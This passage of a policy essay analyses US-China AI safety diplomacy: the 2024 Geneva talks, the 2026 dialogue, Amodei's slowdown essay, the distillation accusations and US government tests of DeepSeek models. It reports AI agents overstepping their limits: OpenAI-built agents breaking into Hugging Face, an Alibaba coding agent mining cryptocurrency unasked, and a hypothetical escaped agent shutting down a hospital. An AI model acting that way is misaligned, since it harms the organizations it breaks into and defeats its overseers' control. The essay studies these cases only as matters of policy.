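Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as one more attempt to hold China back. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, similarly writes that the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese came to get the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI.

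The governments published separate statements the next day. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, compared them. Both sides called the exchange constructive and acknowledged that AI carries risks. Adrienne Watson, spokesperson for the US National Security Council, said the Americans had stressed the need for safe and trustworthy systems. She said they had also "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China), but she did not say which misuse. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania wrote that China had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI.

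So each government used its statement to complain about the other, and Keaten and Chan quote nothing from either about losing control of an AI system. If Watson was thinking of surveillance, her complaint had a basis, because China uses AI to watch its citizens and its surveillance system is among the most intrusive in the world. But raising that in Geneva would also have shifted the talks toward the quarrel between the two countries. People who say that Chinese diplomats politicized a technical meeting usually leave this out. A Chinese delegate might say that the Americans refused to discuss the one policy that was already hurting China's AI industry.

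### Distrust, poor preparation and different fears

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, blames distrust. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had reason to be suspicious, because the United States had imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022 and Biden had ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023. When the same administration then wanted to talk about the dangers of the most capable AI, even a Chinese diplomat who didn't think badly of Americans in general could suspect that any limits would fall hardest on China.

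In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in unofficial exchanges describes a broader theory held by some Chinese observers. They think the United States asks for negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large, in both cases to hold others back. This comes close to the bad-faith model, since offers and refusals both confirm the same motive. The theory does at least predict that Washington will choose one method or the other according to the size of its lead, but in 2024 Washington was using both at once.

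Distrust also doesn't fully explain why the Chinese side talked about chips. A delegation that suspected a trap would have reason to say little or stay at home. One that keeps raising export controls may simply be bargaining, on the assumption that the Americans want cooperation on safety enough to make concessions. Singer mentions that a "chips for safety" deal failed in 2024. Under such a deal, the United States would ease the controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Chinese officials would have welcomed those terms if they were bargaining, but refused them if they thought the whole subject was a trap. Participants' public statements don't settle which view the officials held.

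Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs the China center at Brookings, called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. MacCarthy and Schonander think the discussion veered into politics and trade because one side sent technical experts and the other sent diplomats.

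Bad preparation would explain why the Americans were surprised, but it is less convincing as the cause of the failure, because Beijing picked its own delegation. If Beijing wanted the controls lifted, diplomats were the right people to send. With better preparation, the Americans would have known about that aim in advance, but they would not have changed it, and the two sides might not have met at all.

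Sullivan offers another explanation, that the Chinese found American talk of losing control of AI, or of AI that pursues goals its makers never intended, "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to the way AI was spreading in China. Geopolitechs describes a similar gap among unofficial experts. The Chinese participants mostly bring up chip restrictions, the registration of models with regulators, content rules and copyright. The Americans worry about future systems that deceive people or act outside their limits, and they argue that governments must prepare before a catastrophe happens. Some Chinese experts also ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it has no federal AI law. The Americans answer that California has a frontier AI law and that older federal rules, such as consumer protection rules, already apply.

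This difference explains why the Chinese officials were impatient with extreme risks, but not why they chose another subject. If they cared mainly about content rules or copyright, they could have talked about those. Chinese opinion also varied. That autumn Sun and Zhang, the Tsinghua scholars who warned about politicized talks, proposed an agenda that included controlling very advanced AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that Chinese officials were as indifferent to AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed.

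Sun and Zhang draw on each of these explanations. Besides politicized topics, they name mismatched expectations, as Hass does, and trace these partly to different views of the risks. They also argue that the United States made its task harder by trying to keep the AI talks separate from the rest of its technology policy. They call it contradictory to talk with a country while suppressing it, and say that this weakened China's will to cooperate. Yet talks can work under such conditions. The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons for decades while it and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviets.

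### The nuclear agreement of November 2024

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Peru and both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". It is also the best evidence against Sullivan's own remark about traps, because Beijing endorsed a limit on the use of AI alongside the administration it had rebuked in May, even though distrust and the chip controls remained.

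The agreement is narrower than some descriptions of it suggest. The Los Angeles Times writes that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the leaders' words don't rule out using an AI system to sort the radar data that a president relies on to decide whether to launch.

MacCarthy and Schonander explain why even suspicious governments could agree to it. Each government already thought it wise to leave the decision to people, and neither made its own restraint conditional on the other's. The two writers say the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither had to admit inspectors or reveal what its models could do.

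Nobody proposed to verify the nuclear statement, which removed a large obstacle. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint tests of AI models would let the United States gather intelligence on Chinese companies. They regard deep inspection of a model as unacceptable, yet promises without inspection are hard to verify. The statement also did not require Chinese officials to share American fears about runaway AI, since people who have never heard of AGI can understand the danger of a machine launching a missile by mistake.

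For these reasons, the agreement required little sacrifice from either country. It disproves the claim that China rejects every American proposal for limits, but it is little evidence of how either side would respond to limits that required it to give something up. A government that meant to break its word could have made the same statement, so neither country had much reason to trust the other more afterwards.

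The talks lapsed under Trump, which gave Chinese skeptics another argument. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they didn't seem particularly interested. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers doubt American commitments will survive a change in domestic politics. Trump broke no promise by letting the talks lapse, because the statement on nuclear weapons didn't commit him to further meetings. But Chinese officials who had argued for more dialogue with Washington now had no results to point to.

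### The return of talks in 2026

Both governments changed their minds partly because of Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Criminals with such a model could attack banks or hospitals in either country. By then some Chinese researchers were also studying extreme risks more closely. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

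Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva talks, and during the visit they agreed to start official talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue", which doesn't commit either country to particular practices.

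When news of the September talks came in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the AI race, Asia Times (2026) reported. John Foster Dulles had similarly explained Soviet troop cuts as a sign of weakness. The commentators may have been partly right. Geopolitechs also attributes some of the American urgency to the progress of Chinese models, which by several estimates were less than a year behind. But a government that fears losing its lead can also be sincerely concerned about accidents.

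Trade negotiators from the two countries met for four days in New York and Washington in September, despite a public quarrel over AI safety before the summit. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* carries a statement from China's commerce ministry saying that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would establish the AI dialogue under the same mechanism and had already held the first session.

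This was better preparation than in 2024, because senior officials discussed AI before their leaders met. But it was nearly the opposite of what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July. They wanted technical experts to exchange methods regularly, with export controls excluded from the talks and neither side making its safety work conditional on a concession. Bessent and He have authority that technical experts would lack, but their job is to negotiate concessions, so they may come to treat a safety test as something to exchange for changes to tariffs or chip controls.

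### What the September texts say

After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments put the results in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts together. Both texts include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The texts differ most obviously in their terms, with the Americans writing of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and the Chinese of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

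Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence," while AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any person. The channel is meant to deal with failures of the AI systems now in use, but it would not cover them if officials took "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense.

The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement, saying only that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus. The two sides would have had no need to seek consensus on a term they had already agreed on. Xi may have said something polite in private that Trump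 took for agreement, but the written evidence shows only that China did not object.

The disagreement did little harm because each government could use its own word for the same arrangement. A shared glossary, which unofficial experts from the two countries had already begun to compile, would have helped more by defining "incident". Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other.

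VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, put these questions to several specialists in October. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, getting into websites in either country without permission. This had already happened within one country in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for notifying each other. Without company reports, officials might learn of an accident too late for a hotline to be of much use.

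Melanie Sisson of Brookings divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. In the first hours, the victim may not be able to tell which has happened. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital in Chengdu, and American officials call Beijing to say it was an accident. The call is useful only if Chinese officials think the explanation might be true. If they have already decided that the United States is hostile, they will treat it as a cover story, and American officials who expect that response may not call. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which technical records each would hand over, so that the victim could check part of the explanation.

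### Shenzhen and after

In November, before the next summit, Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose more fully. He told the National Committee on US–China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This was close to the technical discussion the American delegation had wanted in 2024.

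On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and they discussed AI risk. This counts against the idea that Beijing won't talk about safety while the chip controls last, though the controls may still have influenced its decision to talk. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, said that China needed to stop the spiral of new controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so, so talking about AI safety may have been one way to keep him friendly.

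Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent went further on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he spoke only of a "major military operation". This narrower rule would let drones choose their own targets in an attack that a general had approved, which the first rule would forbid.

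VOA reported the following week that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

After all three summits, American officials claimed more agreement than Chinese officials confirmed: a protocol in May, a shared term in September and a military rule in November. Trump's officials wanted results to announce at home, and Chinese officials may have preferred to publish only what they had cleared in advance. The gap does not have to mean bad faith, though a suspicious reader in Beijing could conclude that Washington attributes to Xi things he did not say, and a suspicious reader in Washington could conclude that Beijing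 avoids any promise it might have to keep. In 2024 the two sides had avoided differing accounts by endorsing the same sentence about nuclear weapons.

Bessent's public statements gave firmer support to Chinese suspicion about American aims. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Cui summarized Bessent's position fairly and without stereotyping. That position leaves room for cooperation, since a country can try to stay ahead and still warn its rival about an escaped AI agent.

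It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session. AsiaOne, The Straits Times and KJZZ describe the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen and mention no other meeting. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text there that defined an "incident" would go further than anything the two governments have put in writing.

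## The belief that AI safety is a way to contain China: the dispute of September 2026

Chinese officials and scholars who distrust American proposals on AI safety usually begin with the chip controls. Washington cited national security to justify both those controls and its trade blacklisting of Chinese companies. The critics argue that it could likewise cite safety to justify further restrictions. This inference is easier to make in Chinese than in English because one word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security".

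Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always stay under human control, The Korea Times reports, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

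Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai had made a more detailed case in May, summarized in the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models, as long as both sides contributed. She said China would not join a risk assessment system that the United States had designed alone. She also warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Xi and Cai both accept that AI carries serious risks, but they object to rules that one country writes and another has to follow.

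Believing that some Americans will use safety to justify restrictions they want for other reasons is different from believing that the safety concern itself is a pretext. There are plausible examples of such use in both countries. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) mentions that Washington restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, adds that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. These warnings may have been sound, but they also hurt rivals' products.

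### The week of accusations

In an article published on 3 September, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions just before their talks. Five days later, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024.

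China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said Washington was "politicizing and weaponizing" it. In the Chinese original, reported in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the word rendered as "weaponizing" is the milder *gongjuhua*, to turn something into a tool. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates it as "instrumentalizes". The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but repeated that China was willing to hold AI talks.

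On 10 September, Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed their users to Claude to capture the exchanges as training data, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. Anthropic said these users included people from China's armed forces and defense companies, who had entered surveillance data and weapons plans.

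On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the same company, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Global Times answered the next day with an editorial calling it a "Cold War playbook". Other state media described the proposal as a ploy to delay Chinese AI. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". For Chinese readers, Amodei's appeal for cooperation was the third American statement about Chinese AI in five days. The first two were accusations, one of them from his own company.

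### Two arguments in one essay

The safety argument in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has little to do with China. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cites the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with equally bad motives could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An extra year or two would give researchers time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend.

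His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The first two steps would restrain American companies before anyone asked China to do anything.

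In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted to prevent "unauthorized distillation" by companies in authoritarian countries, and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

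The two parts are connected because a longer lead gives American laboratories more time for safety work. Amodei wants a slowdown that does not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". As an invented example, suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and good safety work would delay them by a year. If they slow down alone, they end up six months behind. If chip controls and a crackdown on distillation stretch the lead to 18 months, they can use the year for safety work and still be six months ahead. Someone who sincerely fears both runaway AI and a Chinese lead would therefore want both parts.

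From Beijing's perspective, the package would give the Americans time for safety by setting China back, although by one estimate in Hindustan Times China already has only a seventh of America's computing power. A Chinese official could call that containment without assuming malice, since Amodei asked for China to stay behind and explained why.

Anthropic's record made this reading easier. Earlier in 2026 the company had recommended tighter chip controls and action against distillation so that democracies would have a "commanding lead" by 2028. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Brazilian report, covers a letter Amodei published on 27 July. In the letter he explains that distillation lets China build better models than its chips would allow, and so partly escape the chip ban. He was worried mainly about authoritarian governments gaining military power, and secondarily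 about misuse for cyber or biological attacks. So Anthropic wanted the measures against China before Amodei proposed the slowdown, and for a different reason.

Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American side in the 2024 Geneva talks on AI risk, later went to work for Anthropic. In written testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that American military and economic leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier". He can believe that and also believe that AI is dangerous, but anyone in Beijing who had suspected in 2024 that the safety talks served American primacy would have felt vindicated.

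The idea that the safety concern is only a pretext fits the facts less well. Outside evaluators and speed limits would cost Anthropic money, and a company that only wanted to hold China back could have asked for chip controls alone, as Anthropic had before. Donald Trump also rejected the slowdown, but for the opposite reason from Chinese state media, which thought it would hold China back. He called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. Both Trump and the state media judged the plan by its effect on competition between the two countries.

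Amodei also had critics closer to home. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci says the case for export controls may be sound, but argues that nobody should expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger".

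Amodei could reply that softer wording would not change the policy, and that Beijing would notice the chip proposals however politely he made them. He would probably be right, but that also means politer wording would not have prevented the dispute. In November, Amodei (2026) restated his third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". On those terms, China could not win relief from the controls by cooperating. That same month, the US government restricted remote access to chips, as Amodei had asked in September, while the American safety commitments remained voluntary.

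### Whether anyone in China answered the safety argument

In the replies quoted above, the foreign ministry and Global Times discussed the purpose of Amodei's essay and did not dispute what he said about AI. A Chinese engineer replying on the merits could have argued, for example, that AI's help in building new AI is still too limited to be dangerous, that six to 12 months is far too short for the botnet Amodei fears, or that researchers would not learn much in the extra year.

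People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) focuses on Amodei's motives and quotes an expert who calls his claims about China "hostile" and "groundless". The report came from Global Times, and the Russian outlet Sputnik also carried it, so its wide circulation does not mean that many Chinese experts had studied the essay independently. Two people quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) came closer to a real objection. Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of contradicting himself, and Liu Shaoshan criticized him for mixing safety with competition. These are fair criticisms of how the essay makes its case, but they do not settle whether its warning is true.

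Amodei does have commercial interests, since cheap Chinese models take customers from Anthropic. That alone doesn't disprove his warning, just as it doesn't disprove the arguments of the American companies that promoted the race with China.

Some Chinese authorities had meanwhile reached conclusions close to Amodei's. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement, which is nearly the same as Amodei's first concern. After the OpenAI incident, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". In an essay on 13 September, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, promised better tools for assessing AI risks, but he attributed much of the danger to "certain countries" that could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. Hindustan Times reports all three statements,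 none of which was a reply to Amodei.

Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Her explanation fits what Xue and Chen said. It also suggests that Amodei might have found more agreement in Beijing on the dangers of self-improving AI if he had published his views on chips somewhere else.

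*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a candid blog post of 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI run fast on chips. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year. He feels he has to help build it anyway, because if he slowed down, other companies would not. Amodei wants coordination to solve this same problem. But Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. So a person can share Amodei's fear of the race and still oppose his remedy, because it would leave Anthropic in front.

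### The evidence on distillation

The American agencies named six companies that they said had distilled American models, listed the models each had used, and described the methods. The companies reach the models through "transfer stations", a gray market of resellers that hides which country a request comes from. They spread requests over pools of paid accounts and switch routes when one is blocked. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that American companies can look for in their own records, such as accounts that run day and night. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also accused Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fake accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

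Outsiders are in a weaker position because the agencies list models and dates for each company but not the account records behind them. To that extent, the complaint in Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies "provided no evidence" is reasonable. If the agencies relied on records from Anthropic and its American competitors, their charges are also not independent of Anthropic's.

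Some details are also wrong or odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They say that DeepSeek used these models to train R1 and V3, yet most of them came out after R1 first appeared in early 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later, which may explain part of this. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody needs a gray market to use it. The agencies offered these dates and models as specifics, so DeepSeek or Moonshot could use the mistakes to discredit the rest of the charge, though the mistakes do not show that it is false.

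The agencies' largest technical claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development and more than a supplement to it, is inferred from the scale of the activity, which is billions of tokens. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 14.8 trillion tokens for the model's main training, and ten billion would be less than a tenth of one percent of that. But a small number of good worked examples late in training can greatly improve a model's reasoning. To settle the question, someone would have to train a model with and without the distilled data and compare the two, and only the companies have what they need to do that.

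China's commerce ministry denied the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation, but it spent most of its statement defending the technique and attacking the American response. It complained that American companies impose unfair geographic restrictions in their user agreements. This fits poorly with the denial, since those are the restrictions the agencies say Chinese companies evaded. The ministry's objection to the security agencies' role was stronger. Breaking a company's terms of use is normally a commercial matter, and it is fair to ask why the NSA should handle it.

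The ministry also said that American companies, none of which it named, have reported distilling Chinese models extensively. If they have, the comparison is imperfect, because many Chinese developers release their models for anyone to use, while Anthropic sells access to Claude under conditions and excludes China. Washington would be applying a double standard if it objected to Chinese companies learning from open American models such as GPT-oss-20b. The agencies put that model on their list, which the ministry could have cited as an example but did not.

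### From six companies to a country

The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They gave no grounds for this in either passage where they made the claim, though they may have secret ones. Even if the government was aware of the companies' actions, that would not mean it approved of them, let alone ordered them.

Anthropic's own allegation complicates the claim. If Chinese laboratories were passing users' conversations to Claude, and some of those users were soldiers entering weapons plans, then Chinese military secrets were reaching an American company. A government that understood this would have had a strong reason to stop it. Perhaps one ministry knew about the distillation and another knew nothing about the soldiers, or the soldiers chose Claude themselves. In any of these cases, the claim is too broad in referring to "the Chinese government"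 as a whole.

The agencies widened the charge in two more ways. After naming six companies, they wrote that "the China-based AI sector" had turned to distillation. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, they also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies. That worry is legitimate for any capable model, but the evidence concerns how six companies obtained training data, not what the People's Liberation Army will do with the results. Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications objected to this step, telling Global Times that Washington forcibly links companies' technical work to the government and the military.

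Moonshot could answer Anthropic's charge by publishing where its training data came from, and Anthropic could withdraw the charge if the records showed a mistake. But a researcher at a Chinese university has nothing comparable to publish if an American colleague suspects her because he believes "China" steals. His suspicion would be stereotyping even if the charge against Moonshot is true.

The commerce ministry made the same mistake about the United States when it described the security agencies, Congress and the AI companies as parts of one effort to secure a monopoly. Within a week the president publicly attacked the head of one of those companies. The ministry was partly right, because the Americans did agree about chips. But it would have misjudged the slowdown if it had mistaken Amodei's proposal for Washington's policy.

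One of the American countermeasures could also harm safety research. The agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and companies can switch suspected users to a weaker model without telling them. This is a sensible way to spoil stolen training data. But a Chinese safety researcher who uses Claude through a reseller, because Anthropic does not serve China, might unknowingly test a degraded model and publish false results about Claude.

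### Technical proposals during the quarrel

Some Chinese experts kept making practical suggestions. Xiao had proposed a joint technical group that would meet regularly, emergency contacts in each government, and voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither side should carry out with AI. She also criticized her own government for not publishing a clear agenda. After the quarrel began, her colleague Sun Chenghao told the Economist's reporter that a narrow agenda could still succeed and that rogue models and agents would be a good place to start.

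Liu Chong, another Chinese expert, proposed during the dispute that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. For example, there could be three levels. At the lowest, an AI agent leaves its test environment without doing damage, and the company tells its own government. At the next, the agent enters other organizations' computers, and that government warns the other within a day. At the highest, the company cannot stop the agent, and both governments exchange technical records until it is stopped. The Hugging Face break-in would have reached at least the middle level. A case Alibaba disclosed in 2025, in which one of its coding agents mined cryptocurrency without being asked, might also have reached that level.

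A scale like this would meet part of Cai's objection, because the level would depend on what a system did, whether it was Claude or Moonshot's Kimi. Washington could not raise the level merely because the developer was Chinese. The scale would not affect chip exports, so a Chinese official who believed that safety was a cover for export controls could test that belief by asking the Americans to accept the same duties for their own companies.

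Beijing would also have to accept them, and might find that harder than agreeing on the terms. Schaefer thinks that after a major AI incident China would probably close itself off rather than share what had happened, as its handling of COVID-19 suggests.

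## The US government's tests of DeepSeek's models

A shared test could settle some of these disputes if experts in both countries trusted it. On 30 September 2025, the US government published a comparison of American models with DeepSeek's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing unit, ran the tests. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

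In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the tests as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

Politicians had chosen some of the questions before CAISI ran any tests. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" (quoted in Khanna 2026). In August 2025, U.S. senators wrote to Lutnick about reports that DeepSeek was supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. Scientists can still answer a politically chosen question honestly, so the measurements need checking separately from Lutnick's comments.

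### Capability and cost

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. NIST reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and that the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

In December, CAISI published scores for most of these models alongside a test of another Chinese model. They show the percentage of tasks that each model solved:

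| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
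| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, so the American lead was real, and it was very large in cyber tasks. "Dominates" is harder to justify for the rest. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three benchmarks and gpt-oss on six. Gpt-oss is the closest American equivalent to DeepSeek's models because anyone can download it, as they can DeepSeek's. Lutnick's summary fits GPT-5, but he applied it to American AI in general.

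News reports exaggerated the results further. In its headline, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* credited OpenAI and Anthropic with beating Chinese models "across 19 different benchmarks", although NIST had claimed only that American models won on "almost every" one.

NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". It based this on one American model, which cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini. The comparison is sensible for a business that wants the cheapest adequate model, but it doesn't show that American models are usually cheaper. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) reported that DeepSeek cost 35 percent more, which understates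 the difference. A model that costs a dollar is about 54 percent more expensive than one that costs 65 cents.

The cost finding did not hold when CAISI tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI explained that it had excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini for comparison. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI published this result under the same administration, which is evidence against the suspicion that it reports only what suits Lutnick.

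### Weak security and hostile intent

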